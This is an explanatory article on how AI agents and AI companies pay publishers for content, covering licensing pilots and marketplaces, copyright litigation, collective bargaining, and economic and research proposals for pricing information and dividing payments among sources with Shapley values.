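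A publisher that joins can see its monthly earnings in a new panel in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners, but the panel doesn't explain how Google calculated them. If the figure falls, the publisher can't tell whether agents stopped using its articles, Google changed the formula, or a competitor published something better. It can leave the pilot at any time, but it can't judge whether the payment is fair. Critics told Davies and Guaglione that the scheme looked like a legal fig leaf. Google calls it an early pilot for learning how to reward high-quality content. Google had approached at least dozens of publishers, and small and mid-sized sites showed more interest than large ones.

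Parallel Web Systems, founded by the former Twitter chief executive Parag Agrawal, also pays by estimated contribution. It sells web access to companies that build agents, including the legal AI company Harvey. In May 2026, it launched Index, which estimates how much each source contributed to a finished task and how much the task was worth. The estimate draws on the Shapley value, which is the average amount a participant adds, taken over every order in which the participants could join. A source with unusual information should earn more than one that repeats what others have published.

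The launch partners included *The Atlantic*, the press-release distributor PR Newswire, the company-data providers PitchBook and ZoomInfo, and several independent newsletter writers. Site owners can enter their web address to see how Parallel's agents use their material. Index initially covered only agents that used Parallel's tools, so it could not pay site owners when ChatGPT or Gemini read their material unless those products adopted Index.

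Most of these details come from Fortune, which takes part in Index and receives a share of advertising revenue through it. Fortune still raises a fair concern that publishers may come to depend on another intermediary. Investors valued Parallel, a young company, at $2 billion in April 2026, so it can spend money while it looks for a workable price. Its payments therefore don't show what agents' users would pay for the same content.

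### Subscriptions to professional data

Financial, legal and medical information was expensive long before AI agents began to read it, and many providers still sell it by subscription. An agent usually reaches a provider's database through a tool connection, often one that uses the MCP standard. It sends a query, such as a company's name and a year, and the provider's server checks the customer's credentials and returns the matching records. The agent never opens a web page, so it doesn't receive a 402 "Payment Required" reply.

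In July 2025, Anthropic introduced a version of Claude for financial firms with connections to FactSet, S&P Global and PitchBook, among others. A month earlier, LexisNexis, which sells legal research, agreed to make its content available through Harvey. OpenEvidence, whose software answers doctors' clinical questions, has licences with the publishers of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*. With connections like Claude's, the user's employer often needs its own subscription, whereas OpenEvidence obtains the rights itself and includes the material in its service.

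A data seller that runs its own database can log every query. This makes billing straightforward, but a bank may not want the seller to learn which takeover target its agent is studying. Subscriptions also affect what agents can know, so two agents built on the same model can give different answers about a private company if only one user's employer pays for the records.

Companies may also need permission to feed their own copies of articles to an AI system. Publishers Weekly's *CCC Launches Collective Licensing for AI* describes an annual licence from the Copyright Clearance Center that covers internal use of works from many publishers. The licence grants rights to use the material but doesn't connect an agent to a database.

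### Why AI companies pay

Copyright law gives AI companies a reason to buy licences, but courts have not settled when those companies need a licence. In the United States, they rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors, including how far the copying transforms the work and how it affects the work's market.

In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had lawfully bought was fair use, but that its collection of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle the case. The settlement shows that acquiring text unlawfully can be expensive, but it doesn't establish that a company needs a licence to train on text it acquired lawfully.

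*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Other news publishers have joined the litigation, and together they assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). In early November 2026, they were still waiting for a ruling on fair use. The US government supports the AI companies on training (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The news organisations respond that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles (Law360, *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*).

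Agents raise a separate legal question because they fetch articles and may repeat parts of them in answers. On 29 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. According to Rijo, the foundation argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. The law professor Matthew Sag, whom OpenAI cites for his support of fair use in training, accepts part of this distinction and sees a plausible case for licences when agents quote or closely paraphrase what they retrieve.

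Sag argues that licences for training can't scale because one work adds almost nothing to a vast training set. At its usual pace, *The New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) that Meta used to train its Llama 3 model. In retrieval, however, a single document can determine the answer. If only one magazine has tested a car seat, an agent asked about the seat's safety has a strong reason to pay to read the results.

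The licences themselves may influence the courts. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, a US group that campaigns against monopolies, argues in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026) that content marketplaces prove a licensing market exists, which unlicensed copying can harm. The judge in the Anthropic case rejected a similar argument about training, holding that copyright law did not entitle the authors to that licensing market. Courts may be more receptive to the argument when it concerns retrieval, because an answer can replace a visit to the article.

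Some AI companies pay to end a lawsuit. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* settled with OpenAI in 2026 by signing a commercial agreement. By June, publishers had brought around a dozen claims against OpenAI and about six against Perplexity, according to Tobitt. Smaller AI companies have another reason to buy licences. Radsch points out that, unlike Google and Microsoft, they can't afford to promise to cover their customers' copyright damages.

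Technical barriers add to the pressure, although a paywall alone may not keep AI companies out. *AI is consuming human knowledge* (Wagman, 2026) quotes court filings showing that an OpenAI researcher told Greg Brockman, the company's president, about a "hack" for getting past the paywall of *The New York Times*, and that Brockman replied "ah nice."

AI companies also pay for information that they can't get easily or quickly enough elsewhere. Davies observes that whenever Meta launches its Muse assistant in another country, new users there ask about local news, sport and politics. Ehsan connects Anthropic's deal with the Associated Press to election night, when vote counts change by the minute and training data is useless. Microsoft says premium content meaningfully improved answers in its own tests with Copilot, but its launch statement includes no figures. Microsoft also has an interest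 in the result because it runs the marketplace.

### Who gets paid and who can afford to buy

A 2026 Open Markets Institute report on the market, by Radsch and Karina Montoya, is based on more than 35 interviews and consultations. They found that a few large publishers have direct contracts, a growing group of intermediaries offers marketplaces, and most publishers receive nothing, according to the institute's summary, *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*. In Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), Radsch lists local newspapers, indigenous media and publishers in languages other than English among those left out.

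The evidence on whether language affects which publishers get deals is mixed, but a publisher's size in its home country seems to matter more than whether it writes in English. Le Monde in France, Axel Springer in Germany and Prisa in Spain all have deals with AI companies, and each is among the largest publishers in its country. Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who worked at Google for more than a decade, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Agents could therefore have licensed access to a country's leading newspaper but not to the local paper that covers a reader's school board.

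Radsch also describes a "double bind" in which AI products from Google and Microsoft reduce visits to publishers' sites, and the publishers then turn to those same companies for licensing income. She adds that publishers have to negotiate without being able to see how AI companies use their work. These are strong objections to Google's pilot, which withholds the information publishers would need to bargain. Microsoft's usage reports should help, but publishers still have to rely on Microsoft's account of how its own products used their work.

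Marketplace operators reply that standard contracts will bring in publishers too small to negotiate alone. Microsoft promises to serve publishers of all sizes, and Kolar points to MSN, the company's news portal, where a simple online contract helped bring in 18,000 brands. Business Report's *Inside the AI content marketplace boom* also presents marketplaces as a way for smaller outlets to compete on more equal terms. But the seven pilot partners Microsoft named were large, and included the Associated Press, Condé Nast and Hearst Magazines. Google's pilot offers better evidence that small sites can take part, but their earnings are not public.

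Intermediaries' fees also vary widely. Radsch says that TollBit charges publishers nothing and ProRata keeps 50%, and she compares cuts of 30% or more with the fees of dominant app stores. That comparison is less convincing for ProRata because it provides the product as well as handling the payments. It runs an AI search tool on publishers' sites, sells advertising in the answers and gives half of the revenue to the publishers whose content it used.

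Critics also worry about competition among AI companies. In ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025), the economist Christian Peukert argues that firms with better data can attract more users and extend their lead, leaving challengers with neither. His argument is less persuasive for training if, as Sag argues, one publisher's archive adds very little. It fits retrieval better, because an agent that can't open the only relevant article has no substitute for it. Most of the known obstacles are about price. News Corp, for example, sells to both OpenAI and Meta, but a start-up is unlikely to have $50 million a year to spend. Agrawal also says fixed fees shut out small publishers and start-ups, though he is promoting Index as the alternative.

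### Bargaining together

Publishers can reduce this imbalance by selling licences as a group. The RSL Collective, which manages the machine-readable licensing terms described earlier, has renamed itself the Internet Licensing Collective. It announced Yahoo as its first customer on 12 November 2026, according to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026). *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー* (久遠, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 media brands and publishers take part.

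Yahoo pays a single fee to use the members' content in Scout, its AI search engine. The amount is secret, but it is a percentage of revenue that rises as revenue grows. A start-up with few customers would therefore pay little at first, which answers part of Agrawal's objection. The collective then divides the money based on how Scout used the content and whether it credited the publisher. A publisher may get a smaller share if Scout used its content only to check a fact (Guaglione, excerpted in Deck, 2026).

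The arrangement still has no major AI laboratory as a customer. Yahoo, an early supporter of RSL, is also the only outside buyer that Microsoft named when it launched its marketplace. Yahoo's willingness to try both schemes is weak evidence of whether OpenAI or Google would join. On the day of Yahoo's announcement, Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, estimated that collective licensing could pay publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. The estimate comes from a model based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and no known contract has confirmed it.

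When publishers bargain together, an AI company can't choose the cheapest one, but it doesn't have to buy from any of them. In Denmark, almost all news publishers negotiate through one organisation, DPCMO. It has interim agreements with Google, Bing and others for the extracts in search results, but most large AI companies haven't signed licences. No Danish news organisation had its own deal with OpenAI, and DPCMO sued the company in February 2026. DPCMO's chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google don't dispute training on Danish content but won't pay for it.

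Another group, SPUR, sets common technical standards and leaves its members free to make their own deals. The BBC, the *Financial Times* and *The Guardian* were among its founders. It gained more than 40 members in October 2026, including *The New York Times* and *The Economist* (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*).

Governments could require AI companies to pay for content through a statutory licence, which permits a use in return for a regulated fee. The copyright owner normally can't refuse. The law professor Kristelia García, in ProMarket's *AI Content Licensing*, favours compulsory licences because they would also give small AI companies access. Radsch cites studies from the UK House of Lords and the European Parliament as sharing her report's diagnosis. The Lords committee wants stronger voluntary licensing and no copyright exception for training,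 whereas the European study recommends a statutory licence with fees that a regulator sets. A newspaper that wants to keep its archive away from AI companies would do much better under the Lords committee's proposal, because it could refuse to license the archive.

Radsch also points to Australia and Canada, where laws push large platforms to bargain with news organisations. But such laws work best when the buyer needs the content. After Canada passed its law in 2023, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there instead of paying for it.

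Competition authorities can also intervene when publishers have no practical way to refuse the use of their content. In October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Google had "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator impose special rules on it. In January 2026, it proposed that Google let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews without losing their place in ordinary search results. The proposal didn't set a price for content, but it would give publishers bargaining power, because Google would have to persuade them to stay in AI Overviews. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' content in AI answers without paying them fairly or giving them a real chance to refuse.

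## How information is priced before the buyer has read it

Suppose the consumer magazine has crash-tested child car seats and charges agents ten cents for the results. An agent that requests the page gets a 402 reply with the price, and may also have a title and short extract from the search service. It has to decide whether to pay before seeing the results, because if the magazine showed them first, the agent could answer the parent without paying.

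Economists call this Arrow's paradox. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow explains that buyers can't know what information is worth until they have it, but by then they have "in effect acquired it without cost". The paradox would disappear if sellers could control every use of the information, but Arrow doubts that any law could give sellers that much control. Copyright, for example, covers the magazine's wording but not the fact that a particular seat failed, which is what the parent needs to know.

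Arrow suggests that buyers may fall back on the average value of similar information they bought in the past. That hurts sellers whose information is better than average.

### How good sellers leave the market

Suppose four magazines sell car-seat tests that buyers cannot tell apart before reading them. Thorough tests cost more to run, and each test is worth 50% more to a buyer than it costs the magazine per sale.

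| Magazine | Cost per sale | Value to a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 cents | 3 cents |
| B | 8 cents | 12 cents |
| C | 12 cents | 18 cents |
| D | 16 cents | 24 cents |

If buyers could tell the tests apart, all four magazines could sell at a profit. Since they can't, they will pay at most the average value, 14.25 cents. Magazine D can't cover its costs at that price and stops testing. The average value of the other three tests is 11 cents, which is too little for C. Without C, the average falls to 7.5 cents, which is too little for B, so only the worst test is left.

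*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes this process using the trade in used cars, where a lemon is a bad car. In the model, the cars' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does. At a price p, only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell, so the average quality of the cars for sale is p/2. Buyers value the average car for sale at 3p/4, which is less than the price, so nobody trades. Akerlof therefore includes in the cost of dishonesty both the money that cheated buyers lose and the honest business that never takes place.

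A car's owner can sell it only once, but a magazine can sell the same test thousands of times at almost no extra cost. A low price gives it no reason to withdraw tests it has already run. The magazine would stop running new ones or offer them only to subscribers, so the decline in quality could take years to show.

Akerlof expects private institutions to arise in response, but warns that they can concentrate power. The licences described earlier fit this pattern, since an AI company that can't judge each article can sign a contract with a famous publisher. Buyers can also pay after use, which avoids buying content unread but requires someone to divide the money among the sources.

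### An agent that reads and forgets

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss et al., 2024) proposes letting the buyer's agent read a document before paying, on condition that the agent forgets the document if it declines to buy. A person can't forget on demand, but software can erase a document from a language model's context and any saved notes.

They built a simulated market, the Information Bazaar, which works as follows:

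1. The buyer agent posts a tender, which consists of a question and the most it may spend.
2. Vendor agents search their own collections and reply with quotes. Each quote contains a price, a relevance score and the full text of a passage.
3. Software removes duplicates and keeps the 50 quotes with the best scores, which a ranking model cuts to three. A language model reads those three passages and their prices, then decides whether to buy each one.
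4. The buyer agent pays for the passages it accepts, and the market erases the others from its memory.
5. The agent can post follow-up questions based on what it bought. When it has no more questions, runs out of money or reaches a set limit, it writes an answer from the purchased passages.

The vendors sold passages from 725 research papers about language models. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, generated questions that could each be answered from a particular passage, which the researchers call the gold passage. They selected 110 of these questions. Vendors could not change the price of a passage, which depended on how often other researchers had cited the paper's first author.

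In one experiment, the researchers offered three models two rewordings of the same gold passage at the same price. A sensible buyer would take one or neither. Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 consistently did so. The older GPT-3.5 did so only when the prompt told it to simulate a debate between one character who wanted the best information and another who watched the budget. When one rewording cost more than the other, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 made more mistakes, which could include paying more for the same content. The simulated debate prevented most of GPT-3.5's mistakes but only some of Llama 2's.

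Another experiment varied the price of the gold passage from $0 to $80 in market credits, while offering two alternatives at $10. Both OpenAI models switched to the alternatives as the gold passage became more expensive. Llama 2 was also less willing to buy the gold passage when it was very cheap, perhaps because it treated a low price as a sign of poor quality.

All three models chose better when they could read the text before buying. Llama 2 bought the gold passage alone 18% more often when it could inspect the text than when it saw only the titles of the paper and section. The increase was 17% for GPT-4 and 5% for GPT-3.5. Inspection also led to better final answers for the same spending. In that test, Llama 2 was the buyer and GPT-4 judged the answers. Without inspection, answers stopped improving once the agent had spent about $50. Two people checked 50 of GPT-4's judgements and agreed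 with it about as often as they agreed with each other.

Rahaman and colleagues also offer a proof that inspection can't make a buyer worse off, but it assumes that reading a document never makes it less desirable. This assumption is odd, because buyers inspect documents mainly to reject useless ones. Their own data contradict it, since GPT-4 bought only an alternative passage 15% less often after reading the text. The conclusion still holds for an ideal buyer, which can always ignore what it reads.

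These mistakes were made by older models, all three dating from 2023 or earlier. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 later models as shoppers in more than 80,000 trials, and 13 of them significantly preferred cheaper products. When ratings were equal, Llama 4 Maverick favoured the cheaper product by 93 percentage points. These agents respond to price, but they were choosing among products with visible ratings, so the results don't show whether they would notice that two differently worded articles contain the same information.

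### Whether a seller can trust the buyer to forget

The Information Bazaar can guarantee that buyer agents forget because it controls them. An AI company that runs its own model would receive the magazine's text on its own servers and could copy it before erasing the agent's context. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) analyse how a promise to forget makes new kinds of trade possible, and they identify hidden copies as the reason a seller might not believe that promise.

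*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inventors and investors negotiate through agents in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that is meant to keep a program and its data secret even from the machine's operator. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a cryptographic proof of which program is running. Inside the protected area, the inventor's agent reveals the idea to the investor's agent and the two negotiate. If they agree, the program releases the idea and the payment together; otherwise it deletes everything.

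Stephenson and colleagues accept that hardware can fail, so they split the secret among several hardware providers, k of whom would have to collude to steal it. If p is the chance of detecting each provider's breach and C is the penalty, they put the highest value they can safely protect at:

safe value = k × C × [1 − (1 − p)^k] ÷ (1 − p)^k

With two providers and a 50% chance of detecting each breach, the limit is six times the penalty. An earlier line in the derivation uses a different chance of detection, which would reduce the limit to two-thirds of the penalty, so the exact limit is uncertain. Either version would easily protect a ten-cent article, but an agent that inspects thousands of articles could expose an archive worth far more.

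A buyer that owns the hardware poses a more practical problem. SecurityWeek describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory and extracted the keys behind Intel's and AMD's protected environments. They could also compromise the attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. An attacker could then run an AI model without protection while the seller received a valid proof that it was protected. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a buyer with its own data centre has. A seller would be safer if an independent company ran the hardware, but then both sides would have to trust that company.

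Even sound proof that the environment is protected may do little to persuade a seller's agent to reveal more. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten models to describe inventions to a potential buyer. Another model scored how much they revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. Over 2,000 runs, the average score was 0.30 when the prompt said there was no protected environment and 0.45 when it said there was one. A passed attestation raised the score only to 0.47, while a failed one cut it to 0.09.

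After the passed attestation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed much more (0.64, up from 0.24), while GPT-4o revealed much less. The researchers simulated both the protected environment and its proofs, and a model may withhold information for reasons other than distrust. Still, the results suggest that a market with secure hardware would also need seller agents that can interpret its proofs.

The buyer's decision can also reveal information even after the agent deletes what it read, and better hardware can't prevent this. Suppose an AI company tells its agent to buy a recall list only if the list includes the parent's car seat. If the agent declines, the company learns that the seat isn't listed and pays nothing. Inspection therefore suits a long report better than a yes-or-no fact, unless the seller charges for the inspection itself.

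### Selling information about information

An honest buyer that reads a passage before paying can still misjudge it, because the seller may have left something out. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives a small example in which inspection rewards the seller for such an omission.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a car seat is defective. A seller knows that the seat failed a crash test, which would raise the agent's estimate to 40%. The seller also knows that the laboratory installed the seat incorrectly, and an agent that knew both facts would put the chance at 20%.

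Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use a scoring rule in which an agent that gives an event a probability x scores log x if it happens and log(1 − x) if it doesn't. The value of information is the improvement in the expected score, calculated with the agent's new estimate. With natural logarithms, an agent that reads only about the failed test and moves from 10% to 40% would value that fact at 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9), or about 0.31. An agent that reads both facts and moves to 20% would value the pair at only about 0.04. The seller therefore earns more by leaving out the laboratory's mistake. Yet if 20% is the right estimate, the agent would have paid for a forecast with an expected score about 0.05 lower than that of its original one.

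The proposed remedy is to let the agent shop for information about an offer before accepting it. Another seller could then offer the fact about the laboratory's mistake, and a third could offer evidence about that seller's claim. The process stops at a set depth. The agent then decides which of the last offers to buy and uses those purchases to judge the earlier ones, working back to the first.

The agent has to remember everything it buys while deciding what else to buy. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the example of someone choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and another offers the fact that rice is unhealthy. While the buyer considers those offers, a third seller adds that boiling removes the toxins. A buyer who uses this fact only to judge the other two offers and then forgets it ends up eating rice, while a buyer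 who remembers it chooses boiled legumes, the best option.

They prove that an ideal buyer, before seeing any offers, would expect to do at least as well under this procedure as under any other in which each decision uses only information the buyer has paid for or is currently inspecting. The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone will offer the missing fact. A rival magazine might sell evidence of the laboratory's mistake, but there may be no rival for an obscure product. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a working server for such a market but report no trials with buyers, so it is unclear whether the extra rounds would be worth their cost for a ten-cent article.

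### How a publisher can learn what to charge

A publisher can read its own articles but doesn't know what AI companies would pay for them. Archer, Ghili and Haghpanah (2026), in *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI*, propose a pricing agent called the LM Tree, which learns from whether buyers accept or refuse a price. It starts with broad categories, such as reviews and news, and treats each one as follows:

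1. It tries several prices, each a fixed multiple of the one before. It multiplies each price by the share of buyers who accepted it and keeps the price with the highest result.
2. It collects articles that sold at the higher prices and articles that sold at the lower ones. A language model reads samples from both groups and looks for a feature that separates them, such as a mention of an expensive graphics card.
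3. A language model checks every article in the category for that feature, and the agent splits the category in two.
4. The agent runs new price trials in each half. If the best prices differ, it keeps the split and can divide each half again. If they are the same, it discards the split.

The result is a branching set of rules with a price at the end of each branch. A sale at eight cents shows only that the buyer valued the article at eight cents or more, and a refusal shows only that the buyer valued it at less. Valuable articles also sell at low prices, so the two groups the language model compares can overlap.

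Archer and colleagues tested the LM Tree on 8,939 articles from HardwareLuxx, a German technology site. Each policy learned its prices on 7,210 articles and then applied them unchanged to the other 1,729:

| Pricing policy | Test revenue |
|---|---|
| One price for every article | $160 |
| One price for reviews and one for news | $179 |
| One price for each of eight editorial categories | $189 |
| LM Tree | $264 |

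The LM Tree charged 14.8 cents for reviews that mentioned high-end graphics cards and 8.1 cents for other reviews. News about products worth at least $1,000 cost 2.3 cents, and other news cost 1.9 cents.

The buyers were simulated, so no AI company paid any of this money. The researchers created nine requests for each article and assumed that a buyer would pay up to $0.004 per AI crawler view of the article, with a little random variation. A review with 15 views was worth about six cents. They chose $0.004 to make the typical article worth two cents, so the revenue figures don't show what a publisher could earn.

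Archer and colleagues argue that the test can still compare policies, because real demand would probably also vary within categories in ways the text can predict. That is reasonable, but some of the LM Tree's advantage may come from a finer search for prices. The policy with two categories charged 26.3 cents for reviews and 2.8 cents for news, and the LM Tree charged less in both branches of each category. The best shared price for two groups normally lies between their separate best prices, so the simpler policy probably set its prices too high. The LM Tree could correct such errors because it runs new trials after each split. A fairer test would give the simpler policies extra trials too.

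Crawler views are also an uncertain measure of what a company would pay. Those visits were free, and a crawler may return to a page just to check for updates. The simulated buyers ignored other websites, but a real buyer could refuse to pay for product news that is free elsewhere.

A large AI company might also refuse a fair price to get a lower one later. Schlegel and Sun illustrate this with a shopkeeper who sells to the same customer on two days. The customer values the product at the same amount each day, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the shopkeeper considers every value equally likely. A shopkeeper who remembers the first day can raise the price after a sale, so the customer has a reason not to buy on the first day. This shopkeeper earns 0.45 on average, compared with 0.50 for one who forgets the customer overnight. The simulated buyers never refuse a price for this reason. Archer and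 colleagues suggest that the LM Tree could also set a different price for each company's crawler, but this would give companies a stronger reason to hide what they are willing to pay.

The price that earns a publisher the most can keep agents from reading most of the articles they request. When the system charged the same price for every article, the price that earned the most was 5.5 cents. Revenue of $160 at that price implies about 2,900 purchases from 15,561 requests, so roughly four in five requests ended without a sale. Serving those pages would have cost the publisher almost nothing. Arrow considered free distribution the best use of existing information for this reason, but it gives nobody a reason to pay for producing new information, such as another crash test.

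### What an agent can infer from a price

A high price suggests that the seller expects demand and that the information is hard to find elsewhere. Few buyers will pay ten cents to read about a car-seat recall that 20 sites report for free, but the only magazine to have tested the seat can charge more. Invented test results would be just as hard to find elsewhere, however, and the LM Tree would raise the price of a popular review whether or not its measurements were correct.

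Prices can reflect accuracy if buyers discover errors and stop buying from the sellers responsible. Suppose a magazine could save $5,000 by inventing crash test results, but would lose $40,000 in future profit if buyers found out. Inventing them is profitable if the chance of discovery is below 12.5%, because the expected loss is then less than $5,000. A trader can discover a wrong share price within minutes, but a parent may never learn that a crash test was fake. The price of market data is therefore better evidence of accuracy than the price of a safety test.

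The threat of lost sales is also weak when an agent buys one page from an unfamiliar site and never returns. A company that sells annual subscriptions to banks has much more to lose. Inspect-and-forget markets could weaken the threat further, because an agent that erases every trace of a worthless document also forgets who tried to sell it. Such a market would need to keep a record of each seller's errors after deleting the text.

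## How payment is divided among the sources of an answer

When a buyer pays after use, someone has to decide how much each source earned. Suppose an AI company sets aside ten cents for the answer to the parent's question about the car seat, and the answer contains two facts:

- Fact A, worth six cents, is that the maker has recalled the seat. Publisher 1 reported it first, and publishers 2 and 3 repeated it.
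- Fact B, worth four cents, is that the recall covers only seats made before May. Only publisher 4 reported it.

One simple method is to remove each publisher in turn and pay it the value the answer loses. Without publisher 4, the answer loses fact B, so publisher 4 earns four cents. Publishers 1, 2 and 3 all carry fact A, so the answer loses nothing when any one of them is removed, and none of them earns anything for fact A, even though it is the more valuable fact. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) reject the method for this reason in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*.

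### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 and on which Parallel's Index draws, avoids the problem by adding publishers one at a time and averaging what each adds over every possible order. If n is the number of publishers and v(S) is what the answer would be worth with only the publishers in group S, then:

payment to i = sum, over every group S without i, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

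The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before publisher i. The second is the value that publisher i then adds.

Four publishers can arrive in 24 orders. Publisher 1 arrives before publishers 2 and 3 in eight of those orders and adds six cents each time. It adds nothing in the other 16, so its average contribution is two cents. Publisher 4 adds four cents in every order.

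The formula has four properties that suit a payment system. The payments add up to the full value of the answer. Two publishers that would add the same amount to any group earn the same. A publisher that never adds anything earns nothing. A platform can add up the payments for separate answers to get a publisher's monthly total. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) note in *MAXSHAPLEY* that no other formula has all four.

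The formula doesn't specify v, so whoever runs the payment system has to decide how much half an answer is worth and whether a repeated fact has any value.

### Three payment rules

Mobius and colleagues compare three payment rules and prove that each is a Shapley value for a different choice of v. Equal sharing gives a group credit for a fact if any member carries it. First publication gives a group credit only if it includes the publisher that reported the fact first. The all-or-nothing rule makes a group worth ten cents if it can supply both facts and nothing otherwise. This last rule could suit the parent, who needs both facts to know whether the recall covers their seat.

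| Rule | Publisher 1 | Publisher 2 | Publisher 3 | Publisher 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| First publication | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All-or-nothing | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 7.5 |

The all-or-nothing figures come from counting how often each publisher completes the answer. Publisher 4 completes it whenever at least one other publisher arrives first, which happens in 18 of the 24 orders, so it earns 7.5 cents. The other three publishers split the remaining 2.5 cents.

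Equal sharing and all-or-nothing are two ends of a scale. Mobius and colleagues imagine a reader who goes through the publishers in random order and whose satisfaction is x^α, where x is the fraction of the answer found so far. If α is 1, satisfaction is proportional to the fraction found, and the result is equal sharing. As α grows, incomplete answers lose value and the result approaches all-or-nothing. With α at 2, fact A alone is worth 3.6 cents instead of 6. Publishers 1 to 3 then earn 1.6 cents each, and publisher 4 earns 5.2.

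If the reader instead goes through the publishers in the order they published, with α at 1, the result is the first-publication rule. Combining publication order with all-or-nothing value gives the whole ten cents to whoever supplied the last missing fact. Mobius and colleagues treat this slowest-wins rule as a by-product of their model and don't propose using it.

Equal sharing rewards repetition because it pays every publisher that has a fact, however the publisher got it. All-or-nothing rewards uniqueness, and first publication rewards speed. First publication rewards originality only if the first publisher also did the reporting, and an outlet that took the story from a slower rival's reporter would collect the full six cents. It also treats a reprint as worthless even when the buyer can't get the original, an assumption that Mobius and colleagues concede is literally false.

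None of the three methods rewards accuracy. If publisher 4 had invented the May cut-off, it would still earn four cents under equal sharing or first publication and 7.5 cents under all-or-nothing. Mobius and colleagues say this matters less than it seems because invented stories make up a tiny fraction of the news people read. But the studies they cite predate these payments, and the payments could make inventing exclusive facts more profitable.

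### What copying earns

Publisher 1 could try to earn more by opening a second outlet that repeats fact A. It could also copy fact B from publisher 4. The table shows publisher 1's total earnings in cents.

| Publisher 1's action | Equal sharing | First publication | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 2 | 6 | 0.83 |
| Opens a second outlet that repeats fact A | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Copies fact B on its own site | 4 | 6 | 5.83 |

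Under equal sharing, four outlets split the six cents for fact A once publisher 1 adds its second outlet. Each outlet earns 1.5 cents, so publisher 1 earns three. Publishers 2 and 3 each lose half a cent, although they have done nothing different. Copying fact B pays publisher 1 even better under all-or-nothing, because it can then supply the whole answer alone. That copying cuts publisher 4's payment from 7.5 cents to 2.5.

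A publisher gains nothing by copying under the first-publication rule, as long as the records show the correct times and the software recognises both versions as the same fact. The all-or-nothing rule is especially sensitive to matching errors, because a publisher looks like the only source of a fact if the software fails to match its wording with that of other publishers. Mobius and colleagues warn that this rewards being "hard to cluster rather than being first or being right", and they don't recommend the all-or-nothing rule for real payments.

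A marketplace could remove the gain from a second outlet by treating all outlets with the same owner as one publisher. Mobius and colleagues instead identify publishers by web domain, and 16 publisher names in their data appear under two or more domains. They argue that merging identical facts prevents publishers from gaining by republishing, because the marketplace credits each fact only once, however many documents contain it. This stops a site from earning more by repeating itself, but under equal sharing an owner with a second domain still collects a second share.

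Payments also depend on whether the system counts articles or publishers. Suppose publisher 1 runs three articles about the recall while publishers 2 and 3 run one each. If the system puts articles rather than publishers in random order, publisher 1 has three chances in five of coming first and earns 3.6 cents for fact A instead of two. Mobius and colleagues, who call this a subsidy for volume, found that switching from publishers to articles moved 5.6% of all payments in their data to different publishers.

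### Splitting articles into facts

To apply any of these rules, a marketplace has to know which facts an answer used and who published them. Mobius and colleagues built a working prototype that prepares this information before anyone asks a question:

1. When the crawler finds a new article, a language model splits it into short statements, which the researchers call blocks. A news block records an event, such as the recall. A commentary block records an opinion, a reaction or some context.
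2. The model arranges the blocks in a tree, with each comment attached to the event it concerns.
3. Software merges blocks from different articles that express the same thing. It compares each comment together with its event, since "This decision was a mistake" could refer to almost anything.
4. The index stores each merged block once, with a list of the publishers that carried it and the time each published it.

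When a question arrives, a search engine retrieves articles as usual, but the answering model receives their blocks instead of their full text. It cites the blocks it uses, and the system looks up who should share the payment. A publisher can therefore earn money for a fact even if the search engine retrieved only a competitor's article.

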